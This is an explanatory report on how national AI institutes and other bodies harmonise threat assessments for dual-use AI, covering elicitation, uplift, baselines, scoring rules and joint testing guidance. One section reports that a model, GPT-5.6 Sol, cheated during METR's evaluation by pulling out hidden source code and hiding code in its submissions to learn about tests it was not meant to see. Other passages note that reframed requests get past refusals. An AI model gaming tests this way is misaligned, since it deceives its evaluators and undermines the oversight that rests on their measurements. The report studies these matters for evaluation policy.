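# Shared threat assessment and mitigation guidance for dual-use AI, and how national agencies use them

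## What is being harmonised, and who is doing it?

Dual-use AI is artificial intelligence that has legitimate uses but could also help people cause serious harm, for example by carrying out cyber attacks or making chemical and biological weapons. A model (the trained program behind a chatbot or an automated agent) that finds flaws in hospital software can help an engineer repair them or a criminal hold the hospital to ransom. Since late 2023, several governments have set up institutes to test such models. These institutes, together with cybersecurity agencies, standards bodies and international organisations, are trying to assess the dangers by common methods and publish guidance on reducing them that any national agency can use.

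Suppose two governments test the same new model on the same set of hacking tasks, and each must decide whether the developer's safeguards are good enough. The model solves each task about one time in five. The first government's testers allow one attempt per task and report a success rate of 20%. The second government's testers allow ten attempts and count a task as solved if any attempt works. If the attempts are independent, the expected rate is then 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Both governments decided beforehand that anything above 50% calls for tighter controls, so the first accepts the release and the second objects. Both calculations are correct, but the first measures how often the model succeeds on a first try, and the second how often it succeeds for an attacker willing to try ten times. A minister who sees only the two percentages cannot know that they measure different things.

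The numbers are invented, but the difficulty also arises in practice. In 2024 experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The exercise highlighted how small differences in method can affect results, according to a fact sheet that NIST (2024), the US standards agency, published when an international network of such institutes opened. The test covered general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. Tests of dangerous abilities usually need a more elaborate set-up, so there is little reason to expect them to be less sensitive to such differences.

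A *threat assessment* is a judgement of how likely and how severe a harm is. In the hacking example, it combines the test score with a *threat model*, which is a stated account of who might cause harm with the system, by what broad route, and where the system would help. A *safeguard* is a measure that lowers the chance or harm of misuse or unintended action, such as refusing dangerous requests, monitoring, limiting who gets access, or securing the model's files. *Mitigation guidance* is a published document that recommends safeguards and explains how to choose and check them.

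### How the institutes came together

In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union endorsed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, while each would build its own policies, which might differ with national circumstances and law. A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing with developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union as participants, but not China. TIME reported that Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes at the summit and that other countries followed.

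In May 2024, the same ten countries and the European Union agreed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They wanted "complementarity and interoperability" in their technical methods, and a network to pursue it. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes opened in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the think tank CSIS, recounts that Germany and Italy had signed at Seoul but did not become founding members, while Kenya took the last place. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes the members as technical organisations and sets out four areas of work: research, testing,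 guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. It gives the Network no power over developers or its own members.

Almost all the bodies involved have since changed their names. The British institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on risks with security implications, from chemical and biological weapons to cyber attacks and fraud. In early June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (ARI, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025), and kept it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In December 2025 the Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science,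 with the United Kingdom as coordinator, as the British technology department (DSIT) announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

By October 2026 the American centre had a third name, as shown in the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The wording is consistent with an executive order to relabel AI as "super intelligence" across US agencies. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects at NASA. The centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, still carries the older abbreviation, CAISI.

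This latest change of name seems to have altered little else. The duties on NIST's page concerning foreign systems, work with other agencies and international standards repeat the U.S. Department of Commerce's 2025 statement almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". One of these duties is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" regulation of American technology by foreign governments. CAISI, a leading member of the Network, therefore works on common ways of measuring AI while under instructions to resist some of the rules that other countries might attach to the measurements.

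The Network's own plans changed more. In 2024 its members planned shared approaches to interpreting tests. *Best Practice* (2026), the first joint guidance from the Network (now abbreviated NAAIMES), leaves the interpretation of results out of scope.

### From threat model to national rule

Six steps connect a concern about a model to what an agency does about it: a threat model, an evaluation, a judgement of risk, a choice of safeguard, a national rule or piece of advice, and monitoring afterwards. Countries can agree at one step and disagree at the next, so it matters which step an international agreement reaches.

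The threat model comes first because it determines what to test. In the hacking case, the threat might be a criminal group of modest skill using the AI model against hospital networks, with the AI model helping mainly by finding weak points. Countries can share vocabulary, scenarios, and lists of harms, attackers and the places where a model could help. They already largely agree on the harms. The Bletchley signatories named cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns, and UK AISI and CAISI both work on cyber attacks and on biological and chemical weapons. They agree less on whether a test needs a threat model. When Network members met researchers and industry in San Diego in late 2025, some participants pointed out that many evaluations do not measure risk, and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* leaves the question open.

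The next step is the capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do on defined tasks. Its result depends heavily on *elicitation*, the effort testers make to bring out the model's full ability through prompts, tools and repeated attempts, such as the ten in the example. Test methods are probably the easiest thing for countries to share, since the same code can run anywhere. The Network's 2026 guidance applies to this step, but it covers only tests that software can mark automatically, leaving out tests of safeguards and studies with human participants. Agencies that share code may also still be testing different versions of a model. CAISI, which announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, frequently receives models from developers with safeguards reduced or removed. An agency without such an arrangement may have to test the version that every customer gets,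 and it will then record refusals where CAISI records answers.

To judge risk from a score, an agency needs some idea of *uplift*, meaning how much better people do at a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. A success rate of 89% is alarming if the criminals in the threat model could previously manage almost nothing, and much less so if free software already did the job for them. At this stage, countries could share a *risk threshold*, a level of capability or risk, fixed in advance, at which stronger safeguards are required. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) moved some way towards this by proposing that risk tolerance be defined beforehand, so that a given level of risk leads to a particular set of measures. It did not propose a number, and it left each member free to weigh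 risks against benefits in its own way. That reserve is understandable, because a threshold reflects a choice about how much danger a country will accept for how much benefit, and being good at testing models gives nobody special authority to make that choice.

To guide the choice of safeguards, countries could share a catalogue of measures and ways to check that each one works, though it would still need sorting by type of product. A developer that runs the hacking model on its own servers can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. It can do neither once it has released the model as an *open-weight model*, whose files anyone can download, run and alter. Two agencies that agree entirely about the risk may therefore need different safeguards if the model is released in different forms.

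Then a government has to act, through law, conditions on what it buys, or published advice. It can pass on a common text to its own evaluators and businesses. Australia did this with the Network's guidance, to which its AI Safety Institute had contributed, in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). That document is advisory, but a binding duty has to go through each country's own legislature or regulator, where the wording, scope and penalties will usually diverge.

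If monitoring shows attackers using the model in a way nobody foresaw, the threat model was wrong and the assessment has to start again. This is why the Network's members asked in 2024 for information from monitoring to feed back into assessments. Monitoring calls for shared categories and forms for reporting incidents, but these hardly exist. In a July 2026 comment, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, complained that organisations report AI incidents inconsistently, if at all, and that without shared categories countries can barely compare risks or learn from one another's failures.

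### Four degrees of alignment

*Harmonisation* means making methods, terms or reports similar enough that one agency can use another's findings. It does not require identical rules, and the degree of similarity needed depends on how the agencies want to use the findings.

The least demanding degree of harmonisation is a shared vocabulary, but even this takes work. In their 2024 statement, the institutes counted frontier AI systems, dual-use foundation models and general-purpose AI models all as "advanced AI systems", though the three terms mean different things. "Frontier" refers to the most capable systems of the moment, "general-purpose" to the breadth of a system's abilities, and "dual-use" to how those abilities could be misused. A small specialised program for designing toxins would be dual-use but neither frontier nor general-purpose. The American switch to "super intelligence" adds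 another term to translate.

Reports need more detail to be comparable. If each government in the example had stated how many attempts it allowed and how it counted a success, readers could have seen that 20% and 89% were compatible findings about one model. The Network's members agree that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, but they have not settled how flexible a report template should be. Canada's institute asks for enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use the results, in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published on the website of the country's innovation department. It also wants evaluators to withhold sensitive details such as test questions about weapons, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This is awkward for dual-use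 AI because the evidence another agency most needs to check is often the most dangerous to share.

Under *mutual recognition*, one authority accepts another's assessment without repeating it. OECD members have done something close to this for chemicals since 1981. They accept one another's safety data if the laboratory followed agreed test guidelines and good laboratory practice, but draw their own conclusions about each chemical. The Network's founding documents contain no such promise for AI. Mutual recognition for AI would require agreed methods, a way to check that the other country's testers are competent, and some assurance that the model tested in one country is the same one sold in the other.

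Under identical requirements, the same finding would trigger the same safeguards everywhere. The Bletchley signatories expressly allowed for national differences, and CAISI's instructions on foreign regulation also weigh against identical requirements.

These degrees of harmonisation do not build on one another in a fixed order. Two parliaments could pass identical thresholds and still reach opposite decisions if one country's tests allow one attempt per task and the other's allow ten. Two agencies could also accept each other's test results but apply quite different thresholds. Of the four degrees, comparable reports probably offer the most benefit for the smallest concession, since they let an agency with few testers use the work of others without requiring any agency to give up control of its decisions.

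### Who can issue what

The AI institutes work alongside bodies that are mostly older and use other instruments. In the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), for example, leaders supported a code of conduct for AI developers from the G7's Hiroshima Process and took note of a set of voluntary company promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The work of these bodies also overlaps. NIST announced in May 2026 that a group in its AI consortium would write "zero drafts", early versions of standards for testing AI, and submit them to a standard-setting process led by the private sector.

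| Body | What it can issue | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| The Network (ten members) | Joint statements, findings of joint tests, best-practice documents | Nobody; members keep their discretion |
| The member institutes | Evaluations, guidelines, testing agreements with developers | Mostly nobody, since developers cooperate with CAISI and UK AISI voluntarily; the EU's AI Office, however, enforces parts of the EU's AI Act |
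| National cybersecurity agencies | Alerts and advice on secure design, sometimes signed by several countries | Usually nobody; some can give orders to government departments |
| Standards bodies (ISO and IEC worldwide, CEN and CENELEC in Europe) | Technical standards for testing and for managing risk | Nobody, until a law, a contract or a public buyer demands compliance |
| The OECD and the G7 | Principles, codes of conduct, reporting schemes for companies | Nobody in law; on AI these are political commitments |
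| The United Nations | General Assembly resolutions, expert reports, a forum for talks | Nobody; the resolutions on AI are recommendations |
| Weapons-treaty bodies (the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention) | Decisions and scientific advice under the treaties; inspections, for chemical weapons only | The treaties bind the states that have joined them; scientific advice about AI binds nobody |

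The broadest legal duties in the table come from the weapons treaties, which are decades older than today's models and bind states, not developers. A state that has joined a treaty must prevent people on its territory from making the weapons that treaty bans, whether or not they use a model.

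## How is a threat assessment made, and why do two assessors reach different answers?

Before any of these bodies can act on a model, someone has to judge how dangerous it is. There is no agreed procedure, but the published ones follow similar steps. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks developers to identify the serious risks a model poses, write scenarios for each, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the process. Companies can follow the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Two assessors can follow such steps in good faith and still disagree, because each step involves a choice that the evidence does not settle.

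### The steps of an assessment

An assessment starts with a choice of actor and harm. A gang that wants ransom money and a state laboratory that wants a weapon need different kinds of help, and a model that is useless to the laboratory may be valuable to the gang. The choice also affects the wording of the test questions. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* suggests that testers who worry about inexperienced users could take their prompts from recorded conversations between such users and AI systems. An expert's precise question might draw out an answer that a novice would never get.

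The assessor then divides the route to harm into stages and looks for those where a model could help. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft that CAISI released for public comment under its original name, explains that harm to the public often depends on a chain of tasks, that a model may help with only some of them, and that controls on physical materials may matter far more than anything a chatbot can explain. A poor score on the hardest stage can therefore matter more than a perfect score on an easy one. Suppose an attack needs three stages to succeed, with chances of 50%, 50% and 2%, which gives an overall chance of 0.5%. A model that makes the first stage certain doubles the overall chance to 1%, while a model that raises the last stage from 2% to 20% multiplies it by ten, to 5%.

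Testing comes next, and the methods range from cheap to very expensive. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide to practice among the industry body's member AI developers, describes three. A developer can compare the new model's scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) with those of an older model it already considers safe. It can test for skills that experts regard as bottlenecks. Or it can simulate much of the attack with harmless stand-ins, giving some participants the model and others only ordinary resources. UK AISI planned a similar progression, starting with automated tests that take a few days, then moving to one or two weeks of partly manual work if the results looked worrying, and then to several weeks of work with specialists. Its staff warned against drawing strong conclusions from the automated tests alone, though an agency with a week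 before a model's release may have little else.

To work out uplift from a score, the assessor needs a comparison group of people who attempt the same task without the model, using search engines, textbooks or existing software. Such studies are slow, so assessors often use expert performance as the threshold for danger instead. If a novice with the model still does much worse than a specialist, they conclude that lack of expertise is still a barrier. As the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, this assumes that the risk becomes unacceptable only when novices come close to expert level.

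To estimate risk, an assessor combines uplift with how many people might try an attack, how likely they are to try, how often they would succeed outside a test, and how much damage each success would do. The Forum's guide offers several ways to do this and acknowledges that there is no consensus on any of them. In another invented case, 200 criminal groups each have a 5% chance of attempting a certain attack in a given year, which gives an expected ten attempts. If a model raises the success rate from 2% to 6%, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.2 to 0.6 a year. At £50 million per successful attack, the expected annual loss rises from £10 million to £30 million. An assessor who believes that only 20 such groups exist will estimate a tenth of these losses from the same test results. The more accurate count may well be secret, since detailed risk modelling often requires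 highly sensitive information about threat actors, as UK AISI pointed out.

Finally, the assessor compares the result with a risk threshold. Under the EU code, each developer writes and justifies its own risk tiers and describes the safeguards for each. UK AISI hoped to attach a set of tests to every threshold and define beforehand which results would cross it. This is hard because developers tend to write their thresholds in words, such as giving "significant" help to people with basic technical training, so someone has to decide which numerical test results count as significant help.

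### Which harms go on the list

Assessors can differ before they test anything, because they work from different lists of harms. Developers who follow the EU code must always examine four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation. CAISI's 2025 draft also covers weapons and cyber attacks, but its other examples are sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images. It deals with deliberate misuse and leaves out accidents. A European and an American assessor could therefore both report that they had covered a model's main dangers, even though they had examined partly different ones.

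Terrorism is a more surprising gap. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) compared the main frameworks and found that neither the EU code nor NIST's general framework for AI risk lists terrorist use as a separate category. UK AISI lists criminal misuse but not terrorism. The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not treat terrorism as a separate risk area either, although OpenAI's mentions terrorists among the actors who might seek weapons of mass destruction.

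This is partly because the lists sort dangers by the kind of harm or weapon, and a terrorist is a kind of actor. An assessor who studies biological weapons will probably consider terrorists as possible actors even without a separate heading for them. But much of what Heath describes involves no weapon of mass destruction. He cites findings that Islamic State and Boko Haram have promoted AI for propaganda, attack planning and help with explosives. Some of this might fall under manipulation, and developers who follow the EU code must also look for systemic risks beyond the four. But nobody has to look for terrorist use specifically, so one developer may test for it and another may not.

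Heath accepts that some terrorism scholars consider the danger overstated and the groups' use of AI largely ad hoc and experimental. He also has a professional interest in more testing, because he works as a consultant tester for OpenAI and Anthropic and heads a company that turns test results into governance advice. Readers can easily check his comparison of the texts, but his claim that AI already multiplies terrorists' strength is harder to verify, partly because the evidence is scattered. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* describes interview research on the group's use of AI and notes that no single agency, company or research institution has the full picture. A missing category makes this worse, because no assessor is responsible for collecting the evidence that would show whether the category is needed.

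### How hard to try

Agencies that agree on the actor, the harm, the tasks and the threshold can still disagree about effort. In the earlier hacking example, one government allowed one attempt per task and the other allowed ten. Suppose two agencies apply the same rules and 50% threshold to a weaker, invented model that has a 12% chance of solving each task per attempt. Agency A allows one attempt, reports 12% and clears the model. Agency B allows ten, reports about 72% (1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.72, if the attempts are independent) and asks for stronger safeguards. Five attempts would give 47% and six would give 54%, so the agencies would disagree if Agency B allowed six or more.

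To decide how many attempts to allow, the agencies have to consult their threat model. An attacker who works on his own copy of some software can run the AI model all night and loses nothing when it fails, so even ten attempts may be too few. An attacker who probes a live hospital network may set off an alarm with his first mistake, so 12% is the more relevant figure for him. The choice also depends on whether the attacker can recognise a success. He can see whether a program breaks into a computer, but a novice given ten different pieces of advice, one of them correct, may be no better off than before.

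Agency B's calculation also depends on every task being equally hard. If the model instead has a 24% chance of solving each task in one half of the set and no chance on the rest, its average on the first attempt is still 12%. With ten attempts, it would solve about 94% of the easier half and none of the others, or 47% overall. Agency B's result would then be below the threshold as well, and the two agencies would agree. An agency that wants to reuse another's findings therefore needs the results for individual tasks, because the average doesn't show how difficulty varies between them.

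Elicitation, on which the Network has since issued its own advice, can go further than prompts, tools and repeated attempts. Testers may train the model further on similar tasks or work around its refusals. UK AISI admitted in its early account that it was far from being able to claim that its methods came close to what a well-motivated attacker could get out of a model. Testers can also overstate a model's ability if they tune their prompts on the same tasks they later use for the test, so UK AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

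The Frontier Model Forum recommends matching the testing effort to what the relevant attackers could realistically manage with their money and skills. This is sensible, but assessors can disagree about what is realistic because attackers get better at using a model after its release. Developers may therefore add a margin to their results or schedule a retest. Two agencies with the same score could disagree about how large the margin should be.

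### What counts as a success

Assessors can score the same attempts differently. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, published its findings on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had set the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a full day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR uses the results to calculate a "50% time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length here is the time a person would need. It does not show how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

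Sol's cheating complicated the assessment, and METR detected it more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task rules out. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another case, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about tests that it was not supposed to see. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

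| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement. The 270-hour figure does not prove that Sol can do work that takes a person nearly seven weeks, and Sol may be able to do work that takes longer than 11.3 hours. The estimates of 11.3 and 71 hours do not contradict each other, since both intervals include everything from 13 to 40 hours. The exercise does show that the scoring rule alone can change the headline result more than twentyfold, so anyone who receives such a number from another agency needs to know which rule produced it.

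The right rule for scoring cheating depends on what the assessor wants to find out. A company that wants reliable programming help has good reason to treat cheating as failure. An agency concerned about cyber attacks might worry about the same attempts, because getting at hidden files is close to the ability it fears, and scoring them as zero would hide that ability. The agency would do better to report the break-ins separately than to adopt the figure of 270 hours, which METR calculated to measure something else.

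METR still judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had supplied those scores, and its communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication. METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The judgment may well be right, but METR based it on evidence other than the test that attracted attention, and a second assessor without access to OpenAI's scores would have had less evidence to use.

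### Compared with what?

An assessor who leaves out the baseline, meaning what people could do without the model, can make the model look far more dangerous than it is. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviews early research on whether chatbots could help people plan a biological attack. In a 2023 exercise, small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to try this, and the researchers concluded that the technology would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible. They had not checked what the students could have found on the internet. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, later gave some teams a chatbot and internet access, and others internet access alone. They found no significant difference in the quality of the plans.

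These were exercises on paper. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, made the comparison in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and set them five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the leading chatbots of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet only. The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They received training only in safety and the use of chatbots, and the staff who marked their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

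The researchers had planned to judge the trial mainly by how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people in the chatbot group did (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. One more success in the chatbot group would have made the groups nearly equal. After seeing how few people had finished, they pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that chatbots made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under this model, the probability that chatbots helped at least a little is 85.5%. The chatbot group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked.

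An agency can reasonably conclude from this that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not make the work easy for beginners, and probably did not multiply their chance of success at a typical task by five or ten. The result fits the participants' own reports, in which both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. It also shows how much benchmark results can differ from practical results, because models of that generation already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge.

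The trial cannot show that the uplift was zero. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the actual rates were much lower, which left only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An agency also cannot take 1.4 as the amount by which chatbots raise the danger of an attack. The figure comes from an analysis that the researchers devised after the main result, its interval includes the possibility that chatbots hindered people, and it concerns single tasks in a laboratory already equipped for them. A real attacker would also have to obtain the materials and find somewhere to work.

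The trial may also understate what people could achieve today. Two in five of the chatbot users never uploaded a picture, and Hong and colleagues caution that their result does not estimate the worst case. The models have improved since then. But the trial used versions without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges, so ordinary customers at the time might have received less help than the participants did.

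A baseline can also move. CAISI's draft covers only the additional risk that a model introduces, often called marginal risk, which keeps assessors from blaming AI for information available in any library. But suppose a developer always compares its new model with the last one and allows novices' success at some dangerous task to rise by up to five percentage points. Five successive models that each add three points would all pass, for a total rise of fifteen points. An agency that applied the same limit but compared every model with the resources available in a fixed year, before the first model, would object to the second, because the total rise would then be six points. The developer and the agency could both describe their method as measuring marginal risk.

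### Safeguards and tolerance

Some agencies test the bare model and others test the product that customers use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends testing both, because the comparison shows how much the safeguards contribute. If the model in the invented example refused nine requests in ten at random, its chance of solving a task would drop from 12% to 1.2% per attempt, and ten attempts would solve about 11% of the tasks instead of 72%. Agency B would then clear the model. Refusals are not random, though, and an attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it, which pushes the success rate back towards 72%. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warned in its draft that models trained to decline harmful requests will often comply if someone reframes the request. An assessor who trusts the safeguards and one who expects attackers to get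 past them can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same pair of scores.

Agencies must also decide how much risk to accept and how sure to be about it. Two agencies could both set their threshold at a doubling of novices' success, have only the trial by Hong and colleagues to go on, and still reach different answers. An agency that acts on the best estimate, 1.4 times, would clear the model. One that acts on the upper end of the interval, 2.62 times, would ask for more safeguards. More data might resolve this disagreement by narrowing the interval. But more testing won't resolve a disagreement that arises because one country values faster medical research more or has more to fear from an outbreak.

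### Should precise threat models come before mandatory tests?

Peppin and colleagues want governments to establish precise threat models and sound experimental methods for biology instead of mandating tests that lack them. They argue that a test of biological knowledge reveals little about risk if the main obstacles are laboratory skill, equipment and materials. A law requiring such a test would occupy scarce experts and could alarm or reassure the public without good reason. They recommend studying every step from idea to release and concentrating on AI models built for biology. Several of the researchers worked for AI developers, which would have to carry out any mandatory tests, but the argument does not depend on their affiliations. CAISI's draft contains a similar warning that cheap early benchmarks may suggest dangers that more realistic tests do not confirm.

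Their finding that chatbots posed no immediate biological risk is now dated because it was based on models from 2024 and earlier, and they said it would be irresponsible to dismiss the possibility of such a risk from later models. Their advice on method has held up better. The trial by Hong and colleagues is the sort of study they asked for, and it did find a gap between written tests and laboratory work.

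Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, take nearly the opposite view, arguing that evaluations should look for dangerous capabilities in general rather than for specific pathogens or threat scenarios. They cite an earlier expert panel of the US National Academies, which considered it futile to predict exactly how terrorists or hostile states would misuse biology. Testers who rely on a detailed scenario may miss the route an attacker actually takes. Pannu and colleagues also want the tests done before a model's release, while there is still time to restrict or change it. This is especially important for open-weight models, which cannot be recalled after release.

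Assessors who wait for strong evidence may get it after the models have changed. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out the following February. OpenAI had released GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended, and further models had appeared by the time the results were published. A government that had postponed all testing until it had evidence of this quality would have learned in 2026 about the chatbots of 2025. The EU code reflects this concern by invoking the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess, and it calls for developers to consider the direction of research as well as present abilities. Missing a capability is also a worse mistake than running an unnecessary test, because it could contribute to a pandemic, while the test wastes some weeks of expert time. This argument is weaker for heavy safeguards than for tests,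 since a model that refuses legitimate questions about viruses can hold up the research that protects people from them.

The two camps are closer than they first appear. Pannu and colleagues give priority to capabilities that could lead to human pandemics or similar outbreaks in animals and plants, which is already a rough threat model because it identifies a harm and a broad route to it. Peppin and colleagues do not oppose testing itself. The remaining dispute is over how much detail a threat model needs before a government may compel anyone to test against it. A rough model seems sufficient for requiring developers to run tests and disclose how they ran them, because a badly chosen test can be replaced the following year. Making a particular score the legal trigger for restrictions requires much more detail, because a legislator would need to know what that score means for a person working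 in a real laboratory. Even the largest trial so far could not determine whether its chatbots had more than doubled a beginner's chances or slightly reduced them.

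## What have the national AI institutes agreed, and what did they learn by testing together?

Assessors often reach different answers because they make different choices about method, such as how many attempts to allow or how to score cheating. The Network's members have tried to settle some of these choices in three texts, published between November 2024 and July 2026, and in three rounds of joint tests. The texts became progressively narrower and more precise, from principles for a whole risk assessment to detailed instructions for one kind of test.

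### From principles to areas of consensus

In their Joint Statement of November 2024, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes described six aspects of risk assessment. An assessment should be actionable, so that its result can guide the choice of safeguards. It should be transparent about its methods and results, comprehensive in the harms and evidence it considers, and "multistakeholder", with input from outside experts and the people affected. It should also be reproducible by others and iterative, so that assessors repeat it before and after release.

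All of this is hard to object to, partly because the members qualified it so heavily. They wanted transparency "to the greatest extent possible" and reproducibility "to the extent possible", and each kept the freedom to adapt any assessment to its own circumstances. The most demanding part concerns evidence. Estimates of risk should be falsifiable, and an assessor who believes that a model poses a particular risk should connect that risk to the harm that could follow once people use the system. A benchmark score does not make that connection by itself, and the statement does not explain how to make it.

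By the time the members met in San Diego in December 2025, they had narrowed the subject from assessing risk to evaluating models. In February 2026 they published eight areas of consensus, which UK AISI also posted. Evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before they run it;
- report their methods and choices fully enough for others to repeat the work;
- decide whether they want a model's best performance or its typical performance, and set up the test accordingly;
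- check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts, even when money is short;
- describe each evaluation separately;
- write the main findings so that non-specialists can follow them;
- estimate uncertainty and make the test resemble real use;
- consider different languages and cultures.

All eight concern measuring and reporting, and none covers the safeguards that a bad result should lead to, although the members had put those first in 2024.

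CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and its parent agency, NIST, described the outcome in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). NIST called the consensus preliminary and said it reflected much of CAISI's own work. It also stated the American aims in the Network, including promoting innovation and countering "authoritarian influence". Other members can adopt a rule about reporting uncertainty without sharing those aims.

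### The best-practice document, step by step

The July 2026 document by NAAIMES is much more specific than the members' general request in 2024 for reproducible assessments. The members told evaluators to record the model version, the company serving the model, the exact version of the test code, the prompts and the scoring settings, and to keep complete logs of all output from the model and any automated judge. This advice was for third-party evaluators, meaning testers independent of the developer, and especially for new ones.

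Suppose a small national agency wants to know whether a new model could help criminals attack hospital networks. It has 40 questions about software flaws, and a program can mark the answers. If it follows the document, the agency first writes down its objective. The choice of statistic depends on that objective. An average may be enough to compare three models, but an agency assessing the risk of misuse may care more about the worst case.

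The agency then defines what it is trying to measure, which evaluators call the *measurement construct*. "Finding a certain type of error in short pieces of code" would be a better definition than "hacking ability", which is too vague, provided the agency also lists what the definition leaves out, such as getting into a live network unnoticed. If the task combines several skills, the agency should measure them separately where it can. Otherwise it may mistake a model that misunderstands long instructions for one that cannot find errors.

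Evaluators next choose a benchmark. They can start from the many public tests that come with Inspect, the British institute's testing software, or Moonshot, which Singapore uses. They should read some of the questions instead of trusting the benchmark's title. If all the leading models score nearly full marks on a test, their scores no longer show which is more capable. A model may also have seen the questions during training, in which case its score overstates its ability. If the questions measure only something related to the ability of interest, evaluators have to argue for the connection, for example by using a threat model.

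The members also warn that automatic marking can distort what people choose to test. A program can easily check whether a model has named the right flaw, but judging whether a plan of attack would work is much harder to automate. An agency that automates everything may therefore get a precise answer to a less important question. Agencies should decide deliberately whether to automate, and evaluators should compare automatic marks with human marks on a representative sample.

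The agency now writes its protocol, the full set of procedures for the test. For a fair comparison, the members say that scoring should always be the same for every model, but prompts and other settings can differ, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly and hide what it can do. The agency should adapt the prompts to each model if it wants to know the most that each could do for an attacker, and keep them fixed if it wants to know how the models respond to the same instructions.

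Evaluators who adapt prompts may tune them on the same questions they later use for scoring, which the members call one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. They recommend dividing the questions into three sets: two to five for exploration, 70–80% for tuning prompts, and the remaining 20–30% kept unseen until the final test.

This is sound advice, but an agency with few questions would be exchanging one source of error for another. With 40 questions, it might explore with two, tune on 28 and report on ten. If the model can answer about half of all such questions, the margin of error on a test of ten is roughly 31 percentage points either way, compared with about 15 on all 40. The members acknowledge that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the number of questions in each set matters more. They also recommend calculating beforehand how many questions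 the test needs, which in this case would probably lead the agency to look for a larger benchmark.

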